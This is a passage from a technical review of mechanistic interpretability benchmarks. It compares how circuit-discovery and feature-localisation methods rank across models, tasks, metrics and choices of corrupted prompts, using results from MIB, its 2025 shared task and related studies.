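Exact patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, but it doesn't always score better. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it has the best CMD (0.02) and the best CPR (2.30) in the table. In Qwen, on the same task with the same kind of corrupted prompt, its CMD is 0.49, worse than plain EAP (0.15) and EAP-IG-inputs (0.02). Its CMDs on the private set are almost the same, 0.01 in GPT-2 Small and 0.48 in Qwen, so the particular test prompts aren't responsible for the difference.

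The ranking of methods on Qwen also depends on the metric. Exact patching ranks below EAP on CMD but above it on CPR, where it scores 1.21 and EAP scores 0.26.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's weak results. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. But EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge separately, so that limitation can't explain why they do so much better in Qwen. The smaller sample is a more plausible cause, and running EAP on the same reduced sample would test this.

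Another possibility is that the models solve the task differently. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed groups of attention heads from three models with about a billion active parameters each, none of them in MIB. Removing the heads that attend to the previous word cut Pythia 1B's accuracy on IOI by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo 1B's by 6 points. The most important heads in OLMo 1B were ones that attend to the repeated name, while in OLMoE they were the heads that attend to the correct name.

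If GPT-2 and Qwen differ this much, a method could suit one and not the other. But there is reason for caution, because Xu measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy on IOI at 13% and Mueller and colleagues measured it at 92%. The two teams' prompts or scoring must differ in some important way.

### A model with a known circuit

Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to solve IOI using a circuit they had specified in advance. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can score methods by AUC instead of faithfulness.

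| Method | AUC on the InterpBench model |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

Exact patching ranks first on IOI in GPT-2 but last here, well below random. Its AUC of 0.28 means the true edges tend to rank near the bottom, and reversing the order would raise the score to 0.72. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this well, since noise should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it.

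Other rankings change too. IFR ties with EAP-IG-inputs, although IFR's CMD is at least ten times as high in all four IOI cells of the main table. EAP with average activations beats ordinary EAP, which uses corrupted prompts, even though ordinary EAP has the better CMD in every cell. One would expect this reversal if ordinary EAP's lead in the main table came partly from using the same corrupted prompts as the test.

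However, these results can't show what causes the changes. The task is still IOI, but the model and the score both differ from those in the IOI cells. Compared with the other seven cells, the task differs too. Computing CMD for the trained model would at least show how much of the difference comes from the score.

### Different tasks in one model

In both multiple choice and ARC (Easy), the model answers by choosing the letter of one of four options. In Llama, NAP-IG beats EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice, with a CPR of 1.87 to 1.05. On ARC (Easy), NAP-IG loses by 0.26 to 1.04 and scores the same as random circuits.

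NAP-IG's scores on ARC collapse only in Llama, on both the easy and the harder half. In Gemma it scores 1.53 on ARC (Easy), level with EAP-IG-inputs, so node-level attribution can handle ARC in some models. Multiple choice has only 50 test prompts, but this doesn't explain the collapse, because NAP-IG scores 1.84 and 0.26 on the two private sets.

NAP-IG wins on multiple choice only when methods are ranked by CPR. Its CPR of 1.87 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits prefer the right answer to the wrong one almost twice as strongly as the full model does. CMD penalises circuits for exceeding the full model in this way, and on that metric EAP-IG-inputs leads by 0.14 to 0.33 on multiple choice and by 0.11 to 0.67 on ARC (Easy).

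IFR's rank on Llama differs between tasks on both scores. On arithmetic, its CPR of 0.89 is third, close behind the two versions of EAP-IG. On IOI, its CPR of 0.09 and CMD of 0.83 are both worse than random. The difference may arise because IFR finds every strong connection, including those that carry information shared by the clean and corrupted prompts. The IOI prompts differ by a single name, so most of the information passing through the model is shared, and a circuit gets no credit for including it. The arithmetic prompts differ in both numbers. This explanation would fit the scores, but nobody has tested it.

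### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. According to Arad and colleagues, three teams entered eight circuit methods, and the results tables include five of them.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and both versions of EAP-IG give to each edge. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

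Nikankin and colleagues changed how circuits are built from edge scores. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign, since such an edge seems to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores and used an optimiser to choose the final set. Brunello and colleagues entered IPE (isolating path effects), which scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

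The table gives CMD and CPR on the private set for the three cells that every team had to cover.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
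| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| IPE | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

(IPE's 0.54 appears under multiple choice because its third CPR value belongs to that cell.)

Like exact patching, IPE ranks differently in different models. On the same task, it ties for the best CMD in GPT-2 and has a higher CPR than the baseline, but it is last on both scores in Qwen. IPE and exact patching both intervene on the model directly, whereas the methods that do well in Qwen use gradients. This pattern may be a coincidence, since it rests on two methods and two models.

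The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three cells, though it ties in one. By CMD, edge selection is best or tied for best on IOI, and the hybrid is best on multiple choice. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

Edge selection has results for six more cells. Its CMD is between 0.01 and 0.08 in eight of its nine cells, close to the leading baselines. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for EAP. Its CPR in that cell is 1.22, higher than either baseline's.

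Arad and colleagues describe their tables as private-set results, but the baseline rows repeat MIB's public-set figures, so the tables compare new and old methods on different prompts. For multiple choice in Qwen, Mueller and colleagues report a private-set CPR of 1.61 for the EAP-IG-inputs baseline, while Mondorf and colleagues report 1.15. The lower value is more plausible because the public-set figure is 1.16. The baseline would beat every entry in that cell at 1.61 but would lose to two of them at 1.15.

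Mondorf and colleagues' CMD baseline also looks wrong. The values they list for EAP-IG-inputs are the ones Mueller and colleagues give for EAP-IG-activations. The hybrid's average CMD is about 0.030, which is slightly worse than the average of the values they printed (0.027) but better than the average of the correct values (about 0.043).

Mondorf and colleagues tuned the sequential ensemble separately for each cell on the validation set, and they recovered the signs of the edges differently for GPT-2 and Qwen. The EAP-IG baselines used five steps in every cell, so some of the ensembles' gains may come from tuning.

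### Newer methods on the same cells

Two papers from 2026 add methods to this comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which computes attributions through a modified copy of the model, on the five Llama tasks. Averaged over three random seeds, RelP has the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Its rank varies less across tasks than most methods' ranks do in Llama, but this result covers only one model and one of the two scores. The figures for the older methods come from MIB's original table, so only RelP's are averages over seeds.

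*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components, and compares it with MAttr on twelve cells, with MIB's arithmetic task split into addition and subtraction. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. JuntaLearner does much better on CMD. The paper sums 1 − CMD over the cells and gets 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which works out to an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr.

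An average of 0.92 is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that random circuits score in MIB's table. A random circuit usually does almost nothing until it contains most of the model, so its distance from the full model can't get very large. There is no such limit for a circuit that overshoots the full model's performance. A method can therefore get the best CPR score with circuits that describe the model worse than random ones do.

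### Circuits that repeat the model's mistakes

Both of MIB's scores use an average logit difference, which can hide disagreements between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) take the prompts the model gets wrong and measure how often the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The hand-found circuits for IOI and docstring were compared with circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG. With average activations as the replacement, the hand-found circuit reproduces 15.2% of the model's errors on IOI, and ACDC's reproduces 11.8%. On docstring, ACDC's circuit reproduces more than the hand-found one, 53.3% compared with 35.8%. But that ACDC circuit has 129 edges, and one with 52 edges reproduces only 37.2%, so ACDC's lead on docstring depends heavily on the size of its circuit.

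Replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts gives the same reversal. Replacing them with constants trained to keep the circuit close to the model puts the hand-found circuit slightly ahead on both tasks.

EAP-IG comes first on both tasks under all three kinds of replacement. It also has the largest automated circuits, with 6,498 edges on IOI (ACDC has 402) and 500 on docstring. Extra edges can restore behaviour that a smaller circuit loses, so coming first is weak evidence that EAP-IG ranks edges better.

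Zhang and colleagues also compare how often a circuit agrees with the model on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong, and they give 95% intervals for the gap. With average activations, the gap on IOI is 84.3 points for the hand-found circuit (82.0 to 86.6) and 85.5 for ACDC (83.3 to 87.6). These intervals largely overlap, so the two circuits are hard to tell apart on this related measure. With corrupted prompts, the gap is 50.5 points for the hand-found circuit and 66.8 for ACDC, and the intervals are well separated.

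### Missing cells and missing intervals

MIB's tables have no such intervals, and many of their cells are empty. Exact patching and UGS each have results in only three of their eleven cells, partly because Mueller and colleagues left out anything that took more than a week. The five shared-task entries fill 21 of a possible 55 cells. None of the five covers Llama on either half of ARC, where the two versions of EAP-IG differ most.

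Arad and colleagues warn that a missing score doesn't show that a method needs a lot of computation, since a team may have run out of computing time before the deadline. But missing scores affect any average over a row, because the averages of methods with different missing scores cover different tests.

Without intervals, the difference between scores on the public and private sets gives a rough idea of the noise. On IOI, the CMD of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG changes by at most 0.01 in any model, even though the private prompts use new names. Scores vary more on multiple choice, which has 50 prompts in each set. In Qwen, EAP is ahead of EAP-IG-inputs on the public set, with a CMD of 0.07 against 0.08, but behind on the private set, with 0.12 against 0.08. For the same model and task, Mondorf and colleagues found that their parallel and sequential ensembles both have a CPR of 0.99 on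 the public set, but on the private set the parallel ensemble scores 0.79 and the sequential one 1.16.

The largest change is on ARC (Challenge). The CPR of EAP-IG-inputs drops from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, and that of EAP drops from 0.82 to 0.26. IFR, which was below random on the public set, ranks first on the private one with 0.47. Each set has 586 questions, and the CMD of EAP and EAP-IG hardly changes. Chance is unlikely to lower the CPR of several methods this much at once, so it seems more likely that the researchers ran the two evaluations differently.

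Rerunning a method can also change its rank. Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on some of the same cells, using corrupted prompts that replace the answer letters with numbers. In Llama, they got a CMD of 0.16 on both halves of ARC, whereas the published scores for EAP-IG-inputs are 0.11 on the easy half and 0.22 on the challenging half. EAP's published scores are 0.11 and 0.18. By the published scores, EAP-IG-inputs ties with EAP on the easy half and loses on the challenging half. With the new scores, it loses on the easy half and wins on the challenging half. The new scores differ from the published ones by 0.05 and 0.06, which is more than the CMD gap between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs in ten of the eleven cells. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they could not reproduce MIB's baselines precisely.

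## Feature methods across tasks and sets of counterfactuals

A circuit shows which components matter for a task, but not what information they carry. MIB's second track compares methods that look for a single variable in an algorithm the model might be following, such as whether to carry the one in an addition. The same method usually has the best average on this track, but the ranking of the other methods is much less stable. A method that finds the wrong variable can also get a perfect score on some sets of corrupted prompts.

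### Ways of dividing up an activation

An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a variable may be spread across many of them. Feature methods rewrite this list in new units, called features, and then select the features that hold the variable.

The simplest option, desiderata-based masking (DBM), keeps the original numbers, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, and learns a mask that selects some of them. The same masking also works on features from principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). PCA rotates the axes to follow the directions in which activations vary most. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger collection.

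Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions itself. It trains k perpendicular directions and patches the activation only along those:

a_new = a + QₖQₖᵀ(a′ − a)

The columns of Qₖ are the k directions, and a and a′ are again the clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts the directions until the patch has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The masks are trained on the same signal but can only select from existing features, so Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS did best.

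DAS could in principle learn the same directions that a mask selects from the neurons or principal components, if k, the number of directions, is large enough. If DAS performs worse than one of these masks, the likely cause is its training or its value of k, which the researchers set by hand. They set k to 16 for the carry and to half the activation's dimensions for the answer to a multiple-choice question.

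### Interchange intervention accuracy

To score a method, the researchers patch the same variable in the model and in the hypothesised algorithm, then check whether the two outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which they do:

IIA = pairs with matching outputs ÷ all pairs

In MIB's example, the clean prompt is "17+25=" and the corrupted prompt is "30+47=". The clean prompt has a carry of 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and the corrupted prompt has a carry of 0 because 0 + 7 = 7. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0, the ones digit is still 2 but the tens digit is 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 32 instead of 42.

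The researcher runs the model on "30+47=", stores the features that supposedly hold the carry, and inserts them while the model processes "17+25=". An output of 32 counts as a success, 42 would mean the patch had no effect, and 77 would mean it had transferred the entire answer from the first sum.

### The order on each task

Multiple choice and ARC (Easy) each have two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. The track also includes RAVEL, a dataset of prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". Its variables are the city's continent, country and language.

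The table gives the average IIA over the model's layers, in percent, with the best layer's score in brackets. Bold marks the highest average and the highest best-layer score in each row. There are no SAE results for Qwen.

| Task and model | Variable | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, PCA | DBM, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | Letter | **88** (94) | 82 (**99**) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
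| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | Position | **76** (**88**) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 | Letter | **88** (99) | 85 (**100**) | 84 (**100**) | 74 (94) |
| ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 | Position | **74** (**84**) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
| Addition, Gemma-2 | Carry | 31 (35) | **33** (43) | 32 (**44**) | 32 (**44**) |
| Addition, Llama-3.1 | Carry | **54** (**65**) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |
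| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | Letter | **95** (**100**) | 89 (**100**) | 63 (79) | 76 (89) |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | Position | **79** (**96**) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Letter | **90** (**99**) | 85 (98) | 49 (60) | 74 (**99**) |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Position | **78** (**93**) | 57 (66) | 65 (76) | 56 (66) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Letter | **86** (**97**) | 50 (89) | 42 (91) | – |
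| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Position | **76** (96) | 57 (**100**) | 53 (**100**) | – |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2 | Continent | **75** (**84**) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2 | Country | **57** (**67**) | 50 (64) | 51 (62) | 48 (56) |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2 | Language | **63** (**70**) | 53 (57) | 52 (57) | 52 (56) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | Continent | **69** (77) | 64 (69) | 65 (**78**) | 64 (73) |
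| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | Country | **54** (**61**) | 52 (**61**) | 51 (57) | 51 (55) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | Language | **60** (**66**) | 57 (59) | 49 (53) | 48 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 rows. The exception is addition in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues describe every method's results as at chance.

DAS leads less consistently at the best layer, where it is ahead in 10 rows, tied in 3 and behind in 5. For the answer letter on ARC (Easy) in Gemma, DAS averages 88 across layers and DBM on neurons averages 82, but at their best layers DBM reaches 99 and DAS only 94. A high average means that a method isolates the variable at many depths, while a high best-layer score requires it to do so at only one.

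The best layer is also an easy test for the answer letter. On multiple choice, replacing the whole activation scores 100 at the best layer in all three models, but only 35 to 74 on average. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last token may hold little besides the answer, so a method can succeed by replacing nearly all of it. This could explain why DBM beats DAS there, since DBM's mask can select any number of neurons while DAS is limited to half the dimensions.

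IOI has a different score because its algorithm predicts a logit difference instead of a word. The variables are the identity of the repeated name and its position (first or second in the sentence), and the fitted algorithm is

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × identity,

where each signal is 1 if the patch leaves it alone and −1 if the patch inverts it. Mueller and colleagues report the mean squared error of this prediction for four attention heads in GPT-2 Small, so lower is better. On position, DAS scores 1.93, PCA 2.00 and neurons 2.05. On identity, PCA is ahead of DAS by 2.18 to 2.19, which is effectively a tie. An error of 2.19 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, and inverting the identity signal changes the prediction by only about 1.5 logits in the first place. Some of that error probably comes from ordinary differences between prompts, but it leaves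 little room to rank the methods.

The results for SAEs are almost as consistent as those for DAS. SAE features have a lower average than neurons in 14 of the 16 rows that include both, tie in one, and win by one point in the other. The ranking of PCA and neurons varies more. On multiple choice in Llama, neurons beat PCA 85 to 49 for the letter but lose 65 to 57 for the position.

That reversal disappears in Arad and colleagues' report on the 2025 shared task, which has new figures for the same methods on multiple choice and RAVEL. Neurons now beat PCA by 66 to 53 for the position variable in Llama. PCA's score at its best layer for the letter variable in Llama rises from 60 to 99, a change far too large for a few prompts to explain. On RAVEL, PCA had led DAS by one point at the best layer for continent in Llama, but it now trails by nine. DAS still has the highest average for every variable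 on both tasks, and SAE features score below neurons every time. Those two conclusions are much safer than any claim about which method comes second.

DAS has the highest average IIA, but it may not be the best choice for finding a single layer to patch. The SAE result comes from one published collection of SAEs for each model (Gemma Scope and Llama Scope), and other SAEs might do better.

### Why the set of counterfactuals matters

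The corrupted prompts determine which mistakes IIA can detect. For multiple choice, Mueller and colleagues use three sets of counterfactuals, which change the position of the right answer, the option letters, or both. In one of their examples, the clean prompt has options A to D and the right answer is D, the fourth option. The table shows the output that counts as correct for each variable.

| Corrupted prompt | Its own answer | Correct output when patching position | Correct output when patching letter | Output if the patch does nothing |
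|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position changed | C, third of A, B, C, D | C | C | D |
| Letters changed | L, fourth of E, Z, F, L | D | L | D |
| Both changed | F, third of E, Z, F, L | C | F | D |

When only the position changes, the correct output is C for either variable, so a method meant to find the position would score perfectly even if it had found the letter. When only the letters change, that mistake shows up, because the model outputs L instead of D. But a patch that does nothing also outputs D, so it scores perfectly for position. Only the set that changes both distinguishes patching the position, patching the letter, and doing nothing.

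The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on the set. Suppose one method perfectly isolates the position, while another replaces the whole activation at a point where it holds only the answer letter. Both would score 100% when only the position changes, but when the position and letter both change, the first would score 100% and the second 0%. Averaged over the three sets, the second method would get 33% for position despite never finding it.

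Addition has the same problem. Half of its prompt pairs are random, and the other half are built to change the carry and as little else as possible. One of these pairs is "17+75" and "11+71". With the carry set to 0, 17 + 75 comes out as 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. A patch that transfers the entire answer therefore produces the same output as one that transfers only the carry. With the random pair from earlier, the two patches would produce 77 and 32.

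The design also explains why the addition scores are hard to interpret. On random pairs, changing the carry should alter the answer only about half the time, so a patch that does nothing would score about 50% on those pairs and zero on the carry pairs, or 25% overall. A patch that always transfers the whole answer would get nearly all the carry pairs right and almost none of the random ones, for about 50% overall. All of Gemma's scores, including those at the best layer, fall between 25% and 50%. DAS ranks last there, but that is weak evidence about how well it finds a carry variable, and Gemma may not have one. In Llama, DAS's average of 54% is the only one above 50%, and its best layer reaches 65%. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in these results.

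Some of RAVEL's corrupted prompts ask about a different attribute, and the others are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking anything. Half the clean prompts ask about the variable being patched and half don't, so a patch that does nothing would again score about 50%. For the country variable in Gemma, Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with replacing the whole activation. DAS ranks higher on both sets of corrupted prompts, although its scores are generally lower on the Wikipedia sentences.

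It isn't known whether the order of the other methods also changes with the set of counterfactuals. The main table and the public leaderboard both average over the sets, and the paper's breakdowns don't cover all the methods. For multiple choice, they include only DAS and whole-activation patching on the set that changes both variables. Publishing each method's score on each set would answer the question without new experiments.

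### Non-linear versions of DAS

Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team to enter the variable track of the shared task. Both of their methods extend DAS by adding non-linear steps during training. One, which Arad and colleagues call the orthogonal method, passes the features through a tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small MLP.

How much the orthogonal method and the version with the MLP improve on DAS depends on the task. On RAVEL in Llama, the orthogonal method averages 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. The MLP version is within a point of the orthogonal method on all three. On multiple choice in Llama, the MLP version improves on DAS by one point for the letter and four for the position. On addition in Llama, the orthogonal method gets 53% and DAS gets 54%, and both reach 65%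 at the best layer.

Arad and colleagues describe the gains over DAS as significant across tasks and models, but the addition result doesn't support that. There are also no entries for Gemma, ARC or IOI, and the MLP version has no addition result.

A higher score from a non-linear method can also be misleading, because a flexible enough feature extractor may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests this by fitting an algorithm for IOI to models of several sizes. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but non-linear functions could still match the algorithm to them. On another task, comparing pairs of objects, linear functions worked less well in some layers than in others, but this difference disappeared with non-linear functions. A flexible enough method could therefore top a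 leaderboard while revealing less about where a model stores a variable.

This concern may be weaker for Hirlimann and colleagues' methods, because the extra steps operate only during training. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls. One would be to run each method on a model that can't do the task and see how much of the method's score remains.

### Benchmarks of sparse autoencoders

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares many more SAEs than MIB does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the suite as having 252 SAEs, covering seven designs, three sizes, two language models and six levels of sparsity. SAEBench varies the metric more than the language task, so it shows whether different tests rank the same SAEs in the same order.

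Different metrics often rank the same sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measures agreement between SAEBench's metrics with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For SAEs with different designs, the average ρ is 0.44 over 30 metrics. The paper calls this broad agreement, but an individual SAE's rank can still vary considerably between metrics. For variants of a single design, Matryoshka, the average is 0.08 over 17 metrics. Both averages already exclude metrics with more noise than signal.

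A small change to one test can reorder the Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only k of an SAE's features. The variants' rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 correlate at ρ = −0.4. The paper concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

The winner also depends on which SAEs a benchmark includes. *CE-Bench* (2025) compares 36 SAEs of six designs, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2 2B, and finds that the top-k and p-anneal designs are the most interpretable. But it leaves out Matryoshka, the strongest design on SAEBench, because the annotations needed for the comparison don't exist. Running MIB's tasks on SAEBench's SAEs would test more directly whether SAEs in general do worse than neurons, or only the ones MIB used.

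## Experiments that change the corrupted prompt

The choice of counterfactuals affects circuit methods as well as feature methods. Several controlled experiments show that the same method finds different components when the corrupted prompt changes. There is less evidence on whether the methods' ranking also changes, and that evidence is mixed.

### Why the corruption is part of the question

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average. For a component e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the score is

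S(e, x, x′) = m(run on x with e patched from x′) − m(run on x),

and the importance of e for the task is

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with the pair (x, x′) drawn from a distribution D.

D covers the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones. A circuit method estimates μ(e) from a sample of pairs and keeps the components or edges with the largest values. More pairs bring the estimate closer to μ(e), but changing the rule for drawing x′ changes μ(e) itself. Two teams using different corruptions could therefore find different circuits even with unlimited data and no mistakes. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

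For example, Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The table gives only the three names in each prompt.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | One name is new | Where the model represents the names |
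| John and Mary … Mary | The other person gives the milk | The right answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names are new | All the components the task needs |

The second and third corruptions both change the answer from Mary to John. The second corruption also moves the answer from the second name to the first, while the third leaves its position unchanged. A head that records only whether the answer is the second name has a different activation under the second corruption, so patching it can change the output. Under the third corruption, its activation is the same in both prompts, so patching it does nothing.

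MIB's IOI prompts follow the fourth pattern and Conmy and colleagues' follow the fifth, so the two sets of results estimate different averages even though both are labeled "IOI".

A component can be essential and still have no measured effect. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, patching corrupted activations into the clean run identifies the head and the neuron. If only "Peace" changes, the head still copies "Nobel", so patching it makes no difference even though the circuit can't work without it.

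Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, because these help show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A benchmark that uses one corruption both to find circuits and to test them loses one of these advantages.

### Replacing a word or adding noise

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) kept the model, task and method the same and changed only the corruption. They used 500 IOI prompts with GPT-2 Small and corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in two ways. Token replacement substitutes the other name, which gives another valid IOI sentence. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the name's embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings.

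They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored one head at a time to its clean activation. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads in the hand-found circuit they detected when they measured effects by the probability of the correct name.

| Group of heads | What they do | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
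|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the right name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | Direct the name movers to the right name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | Push against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | Follow repeated sequences | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each corruption detects 6 of the 13 heads, so both would get the same score if we counted only the number of heads found, even though at least four heads are detected with only one of the two. The detected sets also differ when the score is logit difference or KL divergence.

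The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Patching misses most of the name movers when the second mention is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, patching found all three under almost every combination of corruption and score. They suggest that the second experiment traces the names themselves through the model because the names change while their positions stay fixed.

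Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways no real sentence would. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement keeps this pattern, but the two names swap roles. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the first mention of the repeated one.

This damage makes other heads look less important. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers all of the lost logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half under noise (0.49). Noise also makes one head that detects repetition appear to hurt performance, while earlier work found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend token replacement whenever a suitable word exists.

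Some of the differences come from how the corruption interacts with the score. With token replacement, the corrupted model gives the right name a probability of 0.03 on average. Restoring a negative head can lower this by at most 0.03, and the cut-off for detection is a change of about −0.027, so one negative name mover, which scores −0.022, goes undetected. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so it has more room to fall. If random names replace all three names, the probability is only 0.0005 and neither negative head can be detected using probability, though logit difference still finds them. Someone who compared corruptions using only probability would wrongly conclude that negative heads don't matter when all the names change.

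The problem also appears in factual recall. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts and found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with token replacement. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

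### The strength and type of replacement

Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and ran circuit discovery with different random draws. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index and calculated its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2.

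At the peak, overlap varied most between pairs of circuits, but average overlap was not necessarily lowest there. One plausible explanation is that 0.2 is near the point where noise starts to hide the information the model needs, so some draws hide it and others don't. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar threshold in factual recall, where noise slightly weaker than usual lets the model recover the right answer. A ranking based on one amplitude near such a threshold could depend heavily on the draw.

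Méloux and colleagues also changed the type of replacement while keeping the method and data fixed. They ran EAP-IG-inputs on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with three types: activations from corrupted prompts, average activations, and averages calculated separately for each position. The tasks were greater-than, IOI and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

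On subject-verb agreement, the type of replacement hardly mattered. Corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 25 edges, and average activations gave 24 of the same edges. On greater-than, corrupted prompts gave 16 edges, all of them among the 28 found with average activations. But the circuit from position-specific averages had 33 edges and shared only 14 with those 28. (The shared counts follow from the reported circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.)

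On IOI, the circuit from position-specific averages had 6 edges and shared only 2 with each of the other circuits, which had 7 edges each. These circuits are weak evidence about the model, though, because their top answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. With so few edges, small changes in the scores can also replace much of a circuit.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer an explanation for such differences. Replacing an activation deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces each activation with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

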